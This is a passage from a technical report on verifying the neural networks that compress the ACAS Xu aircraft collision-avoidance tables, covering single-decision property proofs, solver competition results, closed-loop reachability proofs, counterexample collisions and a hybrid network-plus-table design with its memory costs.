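| 4 | slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way | not clear of conflict | 42 | holds on all | 3.5 |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | holds | 5.4 |
| 6 | intruder far enough away | clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 50.1 |
| 7 | large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | unfinished | |
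| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | fails | 11.1 |
| 9 | intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | strong left | 1 | holds | 27.7 |
| 10 | intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 5.5 |

Property 3 concerns an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost directly at the ownship. The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second (581 knots) and the intruder's at least 960 (569 knots). Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks outputs "clear of conflict" in this region.

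Property 8 covers a much larger region, but only for the network that applies when the previous advisory was weak left and the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. The intruder is up to 60,760 feet away, behind the ownship and up to 45 degrees to the right of its tail. Its heading is within 0.1 radians of the ownship's, and both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second (355 to 711 knots). With so much time left, the network should either end the alert or continue the weak left turn. Reluplex found an input for which the network does neither. The table's advisory for that input differs from the network's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

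They treated the 35 failures of property 2 differently. All occurred in networks for which the previous advisory was a turn. These networks strongly favour repeating that advisory, so they can rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable, in effect deciding that the property was wrong.

Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to check stability. They tested whether one network's advisory stays the same near five chosen input points when every input changes by up to a given amount. For one of these points, changes of up to 0.05 on the network's input scale could alter the advisory, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. Larger regions took much longer to check. For another point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. EASA's stability objective, read literally, covers any two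 nearby inputs anywhere in the domain. Proving that requires two copies of the network in one problem, and in 2017 Reluplex could do it only for small networks.

### How current solvers perform

These checks have since become a standard test for solvers. The latest results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 checks in all, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Three of the thirteen tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled every check, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. Even at the full time limit, all 186 checks would take six hours, whereas Reluplex took 110 hours on property 1 alone and left four of its networks unfinished. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since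 all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

The 47 failures do not represent 47 faults. Reluplex had settled 166 of the 186 checks and found 36 failures. If its answers were all correct, 11 of the other 20 checks fail. Reluplex had failed to finish only five of those 20. Katz and colleagues had excluded the other 15 when they defined the properties. For example, they did not apply properties 3 and 4 when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft were at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. In that situation, clear of conflict may well be the right advisory.

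SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds without splitting. It found 38 of the 47 failures but only 54 of the 139 proofs, which shows how much splitting still matters.

Solvers also made mistakes in the competition. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but an answer that the property holds is harder to check. To catch a wrong answer of this kind, the organisers largely depend on another tool finding a valid counterexample. On the ACAS Xu checks, three other tools received penalties for incorrect results or invalid counterexamples. One of them, Agate, received 46 penalties because of a late programming error. Vibecheck, one of the three tools with perfect results, was written in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

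When three separately built tools agree on all 186 answers, the answers are probably right, but this agreement does not qualify a tool under DO-330. If solvers output proofs that a much smaller program could check, a developer would need to qualify only that program. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### The network that did not turn away

Using Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, Collins Aerospace found a more worrying fault in another collision-avoidance network, this one from Boeing. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises the study. The network appears to have been trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so its developers had no table of correct answers to compare it with.

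Marabou confirmed, as the engineers expected, that the ownship always turns away from the intruder when the two aircraft fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart. It also found an unintended behaviour, which is that the ownship does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance.

The fault concerns the system's basic purpose, and an engineer can recognise it without a reference table. The result also shows the limits of the method. Proving the first property did not reveal the second problem, which was found only because someone also asked about incoming intruders.

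According to Cofer, developers may be able to demonstrate that ACAS Xu has no unintended function, because it has a few numerical inputs with known ranges. The ten properties do not come close to demonstrating this, because they were not chosen to cover the whole input domain.

### Whether the properties show compliance

Damour and colleagues raised the main objection in 2021. They argued that the ten properties have no explicit link to the ACAS standard, so proving them does not show compliance with it. The dates support this objection, since the properties appeared in 2017 and EUROCAE published the Xu standard in December 2020.

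Properties 1 and 2 apply only when the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second (about 678 knots) or faster, which is above the standards' maximum of 600 knots.

Property 3 applies only when the ownship flies at 581 knots or more and the intruder at 569 knots or more, so only a small part of its region is within the permitted speeds. It also has little practical value, because the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away and will meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the ownship only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If the full domain is the set of ranges in property 7, property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of it. A network could satisfy property 3 and still give the wrong advisory throughout the preceding 20 seconds, when a turn could have prevented the collision. Bak and Tran found that these early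 networks can be unsafe over a whole encounter, which suggests that this concern is more than theoretical.

A proof of a property covers the inputs between the table's grid points, so it can catch faults that a comparison at those points would miss. This is the usual defence of proving properties, but it applies less to a comparison that covers every grid cell as a continuous box, which solvers can also carry out. Property 8 does not support this defence well, because the network and the table disagreed at the counterexample and a thorough comparison would have found the fault.

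The reply is strongest when the table is wrong. A network that copies a faulty table perfectly agrees with it 100% of the time, so comparing the two cannot reveal the fault. The fault can show up when the network is checked against a property whose source is independent of the table.

A developer could also remove part of the objection by deriving each property from a hazard in the system safety assessment, making it a high-level requirement, and documenting the reason for its input ranges. A proof of the property would then count as evidence for that requirement under DO-333. The developer would still need evidence that the network matches the table.

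### Which properties fail on the reference tables

Boniol and colleagues tested the properties on the standard's own tables in 2026. A table has a finite number of states, so this needs no special solver. Using an exact compressed copy of the advisories, they collected every state that meets a property's input conditions and looked for any in which the table's advisory breaks the property. They then confirmed each counterexample in the original table.

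Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold for all five previous advisories. Property 8 applies only when the previous advisory is weak left, and it holds in that case. The other four properties each fail on at least two tables.

| Previous advisory | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 5 | Property 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Weak left | holds | holds | holds | fails |
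| Weak right | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Strong left | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Strong right | fails | fails | fails | holds |

Boniol and colleagues present this as a discrepancy between properties proved on networks and the logic in the tables. They also object that the original study checked only a small subset of the networks without clearly explaining why. This objection is fair for properties 5 to 10, each of which the study checked on only one network, but not for the first four.

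The failures look less alarming given the original scope of each property. Katz and colleagues wrote properties 5 and 7 only for the case where the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and both hold on the table for that case. The failures occur after weak or strong turns, when an aircraft that is already turning may need a different advisory from one flying straight.

Properties 1 and 2 do fail within their original scope, but it is unclear what the failures mean. Both properties concern the cost of the advisory "clear of conflict", whereas the compressed copy stores only the winning advisory, and Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they restated the properties. The results for both are identical, as one would expect if they had replaced both with the same condition, such as that the advisory must be "clear of conflict". That would be much stricter than property 2, which only requires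 that "clear of conflict" not be the worst choice.

These results therefore show that a property's meaning depends on its exact scope, but they do not show that the tables are unsafe. Checking a property on the table before using it to judge a network takes little computing time. At the average lookup time that Boniol and colleagues measured on a desktop computer, a program could visit all 449 million states in about 15 hours.

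They also argue that their method can check relations between inputs, such as an intruder being no faster than the ownship, while network solvers typically handle only a separate range for each input. But Reluplex could already accept any linear condition, and the advantage is shrinking now that the 2026 competition has introduced a format for conditions that link several inputs or several networks. Ladner and colleagues list 100 additional ACAS Xu checks in this format.

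An earlier analysis gives stronger grounds for questioning a table. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues derived safety conditions from equations of aircraft motion. Katz and colleagues describe the aim as identifying regions of the table's inputs in which collisions cannot occur. Jeannin's team checked the table against the conditions they had proved and found counterexamples, in which the table's advisory did not meet those conditions.

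The table came from a system still in development, so the counterexamples may not apply to the published standards. A counterexample also does not mean that the aircraft would collide, because the proof covers what happens under stated assumptions if the pilot follows an advisory, and the real unit can issue a different advisory a second later. But these conditions are arguably more independent than the ten properties, because anyone can examine their assumptions and proof.

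### What counts as correct when they disagree

Boniol and colleagues ask whether the ground truth should be the tables or higher-level properties that the system's behavior should satisfy. For a manufacturer seeking approval today, it is the tables, because a network that departed from them to satisfy a property could fail the Xu standard's test encounters.

Complying with the standard does not guarantee safety, because the table is the best solution to a model that people wrote, and the model's penalties or its assumptions about intruders may be wrong. If a well-founded property fails on the table, the manufacturer should report the failure to the standards bodies, who can correct the table for everyone. Quietly training a network to behave differently would leave aircraft with different logic in the same airspace.

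Engineers can also be too quick to dismiss a property. Property 2 had failed on 35 networks before the researchers behind it decided that the behaviour was acceptable. They may have been right, but if developers can discard any property that fails, the remaining proofs mean little. A developer should agree with the authority in advance on who can withdraw a property and on what evidence.

The table's costs provide some of that evidence. If the advisory that the property requires has almost the same cost as the table's choice, the table's choice is only slightly better under the model used to compute it. If the required advisory has a much higher cost, either the property is too crude or the model is wrong. The costs cannot be used to tell which, because they come from that model. Simulation with a different traffic model, or a proof based on aircraft motion, could help decide.

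An encounter can also end safely even if the network makes a doubtful decision during it. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) found that small changes in the input sometimes changed the networks' advisories, but its analysis of the networks together with the aircraft's motion showed that they would not lead to a collision.

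## Checking whole encounters, by simulation and by proof

Apart from the simulations in the first compression papers, the evidence so far concerns one decision at a time. During an encounter, the unit issues an advisory every second. Each advisory affects how the aircraft moves, and the new position becomes part of the next input. A network can therefore recover from a wrong decision, or make a series of reasonable-looking decisions that ends in a collision. Closed-loop analysis checks the network together with the motion of both aircraft over the whole encounter.

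### How much a wrong turn costs

Suppose two aircraft at the same height fly towards each other on parallel tracks, each at 300 feet per second (178 knots). The intruder's track is 300 feet to the right of the ownship's, so without a turn they would pass 300 feet apart, which counts as a near mid-air collision. The right advisory is strong left. A turn of 3 degrees (0.0524 radians) per second, held for t seconds, moves the aircraft sideways by about

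½ × 300 × 0.0524 × t² ≈ 7.9 t² feet

Now suppose the network begins with strong right and then switches to strong left until the aircraft pass.

| Seconds until the aircraft pass | Seconds of strong right | Closest distance (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1,070 |
| 10 | 1 | 780 |
| 10 | 2 | 520 |
| 10 | 3 | 280 |
| 10 | 10 | 490 |
| 6 | 0 | 580 |
| 6 | 1 | 410 |

The aircraft can recover from one or two seconds of wrong advice with ten seconds left, but with six seconds left, a single second of it turns a safe pass into a near mid-air collision. The early seconds matter most because a change of heading keeps adding distance between the aircraft for the rest of the encounter.

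The fifth row shows why reversals are dangerous. An aircraft that wrongly turns right for all ten seconds crosses the intruder's track and ends up 490 feet away. That is still too close, but an aircraft that corrects itself after three seconds ends up only 280 feet away. Counting wrong decisions would rank the corrected turn as safer.

### Encounter models, risk ratios and stress tests

Mid-air collisions are too rare to measure a collision-avoidance system's safety by waiting for them, so the ACAS X programme relied on simulation. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate for jet transports at about one collision per 650 million flight hours. Those aircraft fly about 75 million hours a year, so the rate amounts to one collision every eight or nine years.

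The simulated encounters come from statistical models of real traffic. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes one that researchers built from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. It reproduces the way controllers' instructions make the paths of two aircraft depend on each other. Other sets of encounters cover special cases, such as an ownship that hovers. A computer draws encounters at random from the model and runs each one with and without the system. The main result is the risk ratio:

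risk ratio = near mid-air collisions with the system / near mid-air collisions without it

According to the 2025 survey, TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) when one of the two aircraft carries it.

A risk ratio is an average, and it can hide collisions that the system causes. Suppose that without any system, 1,000 of a million encounters end in a near mid-air collision. One system fails to prevent 125 of them and causes none. Another fails to prevent only 100 but causes 25 in encounters that would otherwise have been safe. Both have a risk ratio of 0.125, though an authority might well view the second less favourably.

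Simulation is also unlikely to reveal rare faults. Bak and Tran report that the original evaluation used 1.5 million encounters. That is enough to estimate a risk ratio, because a count of 150 near mid-air collisions has a standard error of about 12, or 8%. But a fault that causes a collision in one of every ten million encounters has an 86% chance of never appearing in 1.5 million runs. More runs would make such a fault more likely to appear, but they would not correct errors in the traffic model. Such errors can arise when conditions change. The designers of TCAS, for example, made assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that suited the 1990s but no longer hold.

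The ACAS X validation team used stress testing to search directly for rare failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how the team obtained prototypes from the FAA and looked for the most likely ways the prototypes could fail. The search uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, which picks the seeds for the simulator's random numbers at each step. Those numbers determine the sensor noise and the behaviour of pilots and aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines the reward for each step as the logarithm of its probability, with an infinite penalty if the run ends without a near mid-air collision. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total reward is the most probable one that ends in a near mid-air collision.

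The team tested encounters with two and three aircraft, compared ACAS X with TCAS in the same way, and reported its findings to the developers. A developer could use the same comparison to look for likely encounters in which aircraft collide when using a network but not when using the table it replaces. Finding none would be encouraging but would not prove that none exist, because the search does not cover every encounter.

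### Following every encounter forward

A proof has to cover all the encounters at once. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer do this by tracking sets of states:

1. Divide the possible states into small boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell, use a solver to list every advisory that the network might give anywhere inside it.
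3. Mark the cells where an encounter can begin, such as those at the edge of sensor range.
4. For each marked cell and each advisory on its list, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later. Mark every cell that this region touches.
5. Repeat until the marks reach a near mid-air collision or the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set of marked states stops changing before it includes a collision, no encounter can end in one, provided the aircraft move as assumed. If the set does include a collision, the result is inconclusive, because the method marks more states than the aircraft can reach.

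The extra states build up quickly. In one example cell, a level intruder is 400 to 410 feet above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. The researchers model an advisory to descend as a downward acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the height difference is between 400 − 2 + 6.1 = 404.1 and 410 − 0 + 6.1 = 416.1 feet, and the ownship is descending at 10.2 to 12.2 feet per second. If every cell spans 10 feet and 2 feet per second, this region touches four cells. The method marks all four, so the possible heights now span 20 feet instead of 10. Smaller cells reduce this growth but take longer to check.

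Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to two simplified systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS (the HCAS of earlier sections). They proved that, under their basic assumptions, both systems' networks avoid every collision in the model, even though the vertical networks matched their table in only 94.9% of states and the horizontal ones in 97.9%.

The vertical proof took 653,600 cells and about five and a half hours of processor time. It guarantees at least 390 feet of vertical separation at the moment when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The proof holds when the pilot's acceleration differs from the assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but fails at 6. It also failed with a three-second pilot delay, because a pilot still following an old advisory to climb could take the ownship past the intruder, and the network would then reverse its advice repeatedly. The proof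 succeeded after the researchers added a rule against a second reversal. Its most important assumption is that the intruder stays in level flight.

The horizontal proof needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and guarantees 1,046 feet of separation. It has much less room for error. It failed when turns were even slightly less exact, until the researchers retrained the networks to alert more readily. It then held with turn errors of 0.2 degrees per second. When the researchers allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance, many cells permitted both strong left and strong right, and they could not prove safety. Nor could they prove it when both aircraft flew at the same speed. The proof's most important assumption is that the intruder flies straight and is slower than the ownship, at 185 feet per second against 200.

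Some such restriction is unavoidable because a proof of this kind has to rule out every collision, however unlikely, while the tables' designers accept a small probability of collision in exchange for fewer alerts. As Bak explains in Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions*, a hostile intruder that is faster than the ownship can always turn towards it, so no advisory logic could pass a proof that allowed for such an intruder. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) aims for a guarantee about the probability of collision instead, which is closer to what a safety assessment needs.

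### The table under the same proof

*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020), applies the forward method to an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million it proved that the networks avoid every near mid-air collision when the ownship flies at 186 feet per second and the intruder flies in a straight line at 142 feet per second.

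The researchers then applied the same analysis to the original table, which makes this the most useful of the forward studies for certification. They also let both aircraft deviate from their assumed turn rates. The figures are the smallest horizontal separations they could guarantee, and anything under 500 feet means the proof failed.

| Start of the encounter | Turn-rate error (degrees per second) | Table (feet) | Networks (feet) |
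|---|---|---|---|
| different heights | 0.0 | 781 | 1,000 |
| different heights | 0.1 | 410 | 819 |
| different heights | 0.2 | 280 | 475 |
| same height | 0.0 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| same height | 0.3 | 541 | 993 |
| same height | 0.5 | 460 | 820 |

The networks did better than the lookup table in every row but one. The figures are lower limits, though, and may be looser for the table, so they do not show that the networks keep aircraft farther apart. An authority should be careful about requiring such a proof, because the table itself fails to qualify with a turn-rate error of only 0.1 degrees per second when the aircraft start at different heights. The proof for the networks depends most on near-exact turns, and it covers only one pair of speeds.

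Manzanas Lopez and colleagues studied the original ACAS Xu networks in 2021. They defined ten scenarios, including a head-on approach, tail chases and intruders closing from either side, and used two tools, nnenum and NNV, to follow a whole area of starting positions in each. In 2023, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that both tools proved all ten scenarios safe for starting positions within 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other. Nnenum took about three minutes per scenario, and NNV took about 39 hours.

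These proofs cover only 5 of the 45 networks, the ones for aircraft at the same height. Speeds are fixed in each scenario, the intruder flies straight, and the unit issues an advisory every two seconds instead of every second. The most important limit is that the researchers did not intend the ten scenarios to cover all encounters. The tools' results also differed. In 1,000 random simulations of one tail chase, their positions for the ownship were 243 feet apart on average and about 1,100 feet apart at most. Both tools gave the result that the aircraft were safe, but a manufacturer would have to explain a difference that large before relying on either one.

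### Working backward from collisions

In 2022, Bak and Tran tried to prove the same early networks safe for all starting positions and speeds, but found collisions instead. Their method starts from collisions and works backward in time.

They first add a step that rounds each state to a grid before it enters the network, hence "quantised" in the method's name, quantised state backreachability. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run it on each one and no solver is needed. The method works for a network of any size or design.

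Next, they divide the collision states into small sets. Only relative positions matter, so they can place the intruder at the origin, flying east. They begin with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The collision zone then needs 4 squares, the ownship's speed 11 ranges, the intruder's speed 12 and the ownship's heading 240. There are also five possible previous advisories and two cases for vertical motion, one with the aircraft already at the same height and one with them converging. That makes

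4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 sets

For each set, the program works out where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. Suppose the last advisory was weak right. The program reverses one second of a weak right turn, then runs the network on every rounded state in the resulting region, once for each possible previous advisory. It keeps only the states in which the network chooses weak right, and repeats the process from there. If no states remain, the collision set is unreachable. If the program reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the networks' range begins, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

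That encounter might still be a product of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding. They halve the grid steps and search again if the aircraft miss each other.

The assumptions favour the networks. Sensors are perfect, the ownship obeys every advisory immediately and turns at exactly the right rate, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The program checks for collisions only once a second, so it could miss some but cannot report false ones. Even so, it usually found a collision in less than a minute. The paper traces four collisions in detail.

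| Encounter | Ownship (knots) | Intruder (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection | 83 | 660 | the ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but too slowly to escape |
| Turn into danger | 68 | 652 | the ownship was clear of the intruder's path and the network turned it back |
| Fast ownship | 571 | 710 | the ownship kept turning right in the final seconds |
| Slow intruder | 66 | 231 | the advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

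The second encounter is the most worrying. The starting positions and speeds in the paper imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight on. Instead, the network ordered a long right turn that brought them within 254 feet of each other. A risk ratio can hide cases like this, in which the network creates the danger.

In the fourth encounter, the advisory probably changed sides because of a jump in the network's input. The angle to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends mean directly behind. When the intruder crossed that line, the angle jumped from one end of the range to the other, although the aircraft had barely moved. Networks avoid this jump in the position inputs if they take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates, as those in the two forward studies by Julian's group do.

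In the fourth encounter, the intruder stays within the 600 knots that the standards allow, so the problem remains even if the other three are excluded. A manufacturer could object to those three because the intruder flies faster than the limit. The third is also a very narrow failure, at 498.5 feet against a limit of 500.

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each case of vertical motion. A batch contained an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same height and 0.07 when their heights were converging, so most batches in the converging case would have found none. Almost all the random failures involved a very fast intruder and a slow ownship, although one sentence in the paper reverses the speeds. The slowest intruder in these failures flew at about 550 knots, so random testing missed the kind of failure in the fourth encounter. The simulations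 drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole range, so their collision rates do not apply to real traffic.

The method did prove, in 32 minutes, that the rounded system is always safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That result has little practical use, because only the bottom of that range, from 592 to 600 knots, is within the standards' limit. With the aircraft fixed at the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, the method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. These proofs depend most on the rounding, since they do not apply to the original networks. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could also help certification, because a network that receives rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

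### Whether the table would have collided too

Bak and Tran analysed networks that copy an early prototype of the ACAS Xu table. They did not run the prototype table or the standard's tables through the same encounters, so their result does not show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. Readers could think it does, because the paper's title calls the neural compression unsafe.

The faults may have different causes. In the first encounter, the network turned the ownship as soon as it could, so a perfect copy of a table with the same range might have failed too. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. They also suggest adding an advisory not to turn, because the clear-of-conflict advisory leaves the pilot free to turn into danger. In the fourth encounter, the jump in the angle suggests that the fault came from the network. Angles of −180 and 180 degrees describe the same situation, so a table's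 designers would normally give them the same costs.

Replaying the four encounters with the table would show which collisions the compression caused, because those would not happen with the table. Any that still happened would be for the standards bodies to address. A full backward search of the table should also be possible, since the table already rounds its inputs to a grid.

### Proofs without a time limit

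Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid following the encounter altogether. They start from the conditions that Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues had proved from the equations of aircraft motion. These conditions define a set of safe states and, for each state, a list of advisories that keep the aircraft in the set. If the network always picks an advisory from the list, the aircraft never leaves the safe states, however long the flight lasts. The whole proof then comes down to one statement about single decisions:

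if the state is in the safe set, the network's advisory is on the list for that state

This is an open-loop property, like the ten in the previous section, but it implies safety over the whole encounter because it is derived from the physics. It is also harder to check, because most solvers accept only straight edges and the edges of the safe set are curved, since distance under constant acceleration depends on the square of time. The researchers' tool replaces the curves with straight pieces, runs an ordinary solver, and then checks any counterexamples against the true curves.

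They tested networks for vertical advisories with intruders in level flight, at 6 to 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", but unsafe for the other six previous advisories they tested, with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate unsafe regions for each. In one example, the network's advisory changed from a climb to a strong descent, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

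The later study's result does not conflict with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that their vertical networks are safe. The networks are different, and the forward method used in the proof covers only states that an encounter can lead to. The later study covers every state in the safe set with every previous advisory, including some combinations that may never occur in flight.

Teuber and colleagues' proof depends most on ignoring the "clear of conflict" advisory, as the earlier work on the table did. "Safe" therefore means only that the network's other advisories never cause a collision, so a network that always output "clear of conflict" would pass. The restriction to level flight also matters, because a partial check with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples even for the two cases proved safe in level flight.

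Closed-loop proofs have not replaced single-decision checks, which Ladner and colleagues still used for ACAS Xu in 2026. But the newer closed-loop method lists every unsafe region within its assumptions, which is more useful in practice than a single counterexample. A developer can use the list to retrain the network or to decide where another controller should take over.

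## Guaranteeing the table's answer, by a stored fallback or by exact compression

A developer who knows where a network fails can use another controller in those states. If the network copies a table, the obvious choice is the table itself. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), the Damour group, with members from Airbus, ONERA and elsewhere, designed a unit that uses a network wherever the network provably agrees with the reference table. Everywhere else, the unit reads a stored extract of the table, called a safety net.

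The design makes sense only if the network and the extract together take less memory than a simpler exact copy of the table, and in the versions published so far they often don't.

### Proving agreement box by box

The developers decide on the ground where the unit may use the network:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose edges lie on the table's grid.
2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box.
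3. Use a solver to find every advisory that the network might give anywhere inside the box.
4. If the table's list includes all of them, the box passes. If not, or if the solver cannot tell, store the table's entries for that box in the safety net.

In flight, ordinary code called the check module finds which box contains the current state. It runs the network if that box passed and reads the safety net if it failed. The choice depends only on the input, so the unit never has to evaluate the network's output. The unit also always produces an answer, unlike the runway sign classifier when its two networks disagree.

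In symbols, a box B passes if

D_network(B) ⊆ D_table(B)

where D_network(B) is the set of advisories that the network can give in the box and D_table(B) is the set that the table gives at its corners.

An invented table with distance as its only variable shows how the condition works.

| Distance (feet) | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table's advisory | strong left | strong left | clear of conflict | clear of conflict |

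These four points form three boxes. Between 4,000 and 5,000 feet the network must give strong left, and between 6,000 and 7,000 feet it must give clear of conflict. Between 5,000 and 6,000 feet it may give either. A network that changes from strong left to clear of conflict at 5,200 feet passes in all three boxes, but one that changes at 4,900 feet fails in the box from 4,000 to 5,000 feet, so the unit would use the table there.

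The middle box needs this tolerance because, under the nearest-point rule, the table changes its advisory at exactly 5,500 feet, and a trained network will almost never change exactly there. But the tolerance also weakens the guarantee. A network that changes at 5,200 feet still passes, even though at 5,300 feet it gives "clear of conflict" while the table gives a strong left turn.

The Damour group claims that the hybrid's outputs are "exactly the same" as the table's. That is true in the 87% of boxes where the table gives only one advisory. In the other 13%, or about 39,500 of the 304,000 boxes checked, the network may give any advisory that the table gives at one of the box's corners. A box with three variables has eight corners. If the table gives strong left at seven and clear of conflict at one, the network could give clear of conflict throughout the box and pass. If the table gives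 strong left at one corner and strong right at another, either turn is acceptable.

Many of these differences will be harmless, but the network's choice becomes the previous advisory for the next decision, so a different advisory in one second can affect the rest of the encounter. This is one reason the group planned to add simulations and reachability analysis. A developer could also tighten the condition by using the table to calculate the extra cost of each permitted advisory and moving a box to the safety net if that cost is too high.

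### The fixed speeds

With all five continuous inputs, the grid has 36.784 million boxes. (The paper uses a decimal comma, so this is easy to misread as 36,784 million.) To make the problem manageable, the Damour group fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second (260 knots), the intruder's at 414 feet per second (245 knots), and τ at zero. That left 304,000 boxes covering the distance and the two angles.

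The group justifies the fixed speeds by arguing that they are the worst case most of the time, since the table's decisions are similar for slower aircraft. This is a weak basis for a guarantee, because the standards allow speeds up to 600 knots and many intruders would therefore be faster. Slower aircraft are also not always safer. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found with the original networks, the ownship flew at 66 knots and the intruder at 231, both below the fixed speeds.

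The group first ran DeepPoly, a fast solver that calculates bounds, which took 14 to 16 minutes, depending on the network. The slower, exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then took another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly had left undecided. DeepPoly was quick where the costs of the advisories were far apart. The difficult boxes were mostly those in which the table orders a manoeuvre.

### Training networks that are easier to prove

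The Damour group tested the original networks and also trained its own. It found that networks trained on the five costs agreed with the table better than networks trained on the winning advisory alone. It also compared networks whose layers all have 50 units with networks that taper. One tapering design, with hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 units, agreed with the table more often than the 50-unit design, despite having fewer parameters (11,717 against 13,305, calculated from the layer widths). The group suggests that the wide early layers help the network represent sudden jumps, such as the quick rise in the table's costs from 0 to 15,000 at short range.

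A network that agrees more closely with the table is not necessarily easier to verify. In *CertifAI*, Pagetti (2023) reports later results for four kinds of network, both with fixed speeds and with all five inputs.

| Network | Boxes passed, fixed speeds | Time | Boxes passed, all speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 5 days | | over a year |
| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
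| "Corner" | 90% | 32 hours | | over a month |
| deel-lip | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The slides do not explain the labels, but "adversarial" normally means that the developers trained the network on deliberately difficult inputs. Deel-lip is a software library for training networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a set rate. With all speeds included, the deel-lip network passed in almost as many boxes as the adversarial one, and checking it took about a tenth of the time. The solver can use the rate limit to rule out unexpected outputs between points, which probably explains the shorter time. Developers who plan to prove properties of a network should consider the proof when choosing a training method.

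These results also make it realistic to drop the fixed speeds, at least for one value of τ. Three days of computing is a small part of a certification project. The remaining difficulty is that about 2.6 million boxes fail, which is 7% of the 36.784 million.

### How much memory the safety net needs

The Damour group records each failed box at fixed speeds by storing two opposite corners. Each corner has three four-byte coordinates, so a box takes 24 bytes. The group reports 974 kB for the original networks, which implies about 40,600 failed boxes, or 13% of the total. It reports 4.1 kB and 4.0 kB for its own regular and tapering networks, which would mean about 170 failed boxes each.

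Those two low figures are doubtful. Christensen and colleagues quote 162 kB and 39 kB from the same paper, and the best network in Pagetti's results still failed in about 18,000 boxes. The 24 bytes also appear to leave out the table entries, which the safety net needs to give an answer.

With both speeds and τ fixed, the standard's grid has 41 × 39 × 39 states for each of the five previous advisories, or 311,805 in all. A plain table that stores only the winning advisory, at one byte per state, takes about 0.3 MB, less than a third of the space for the original networks' list of failed boxes. A table with all five costs takes 3.1 MB, so the hybrid may save memory if the unit needs the costs, but not if it needs only the advisory.

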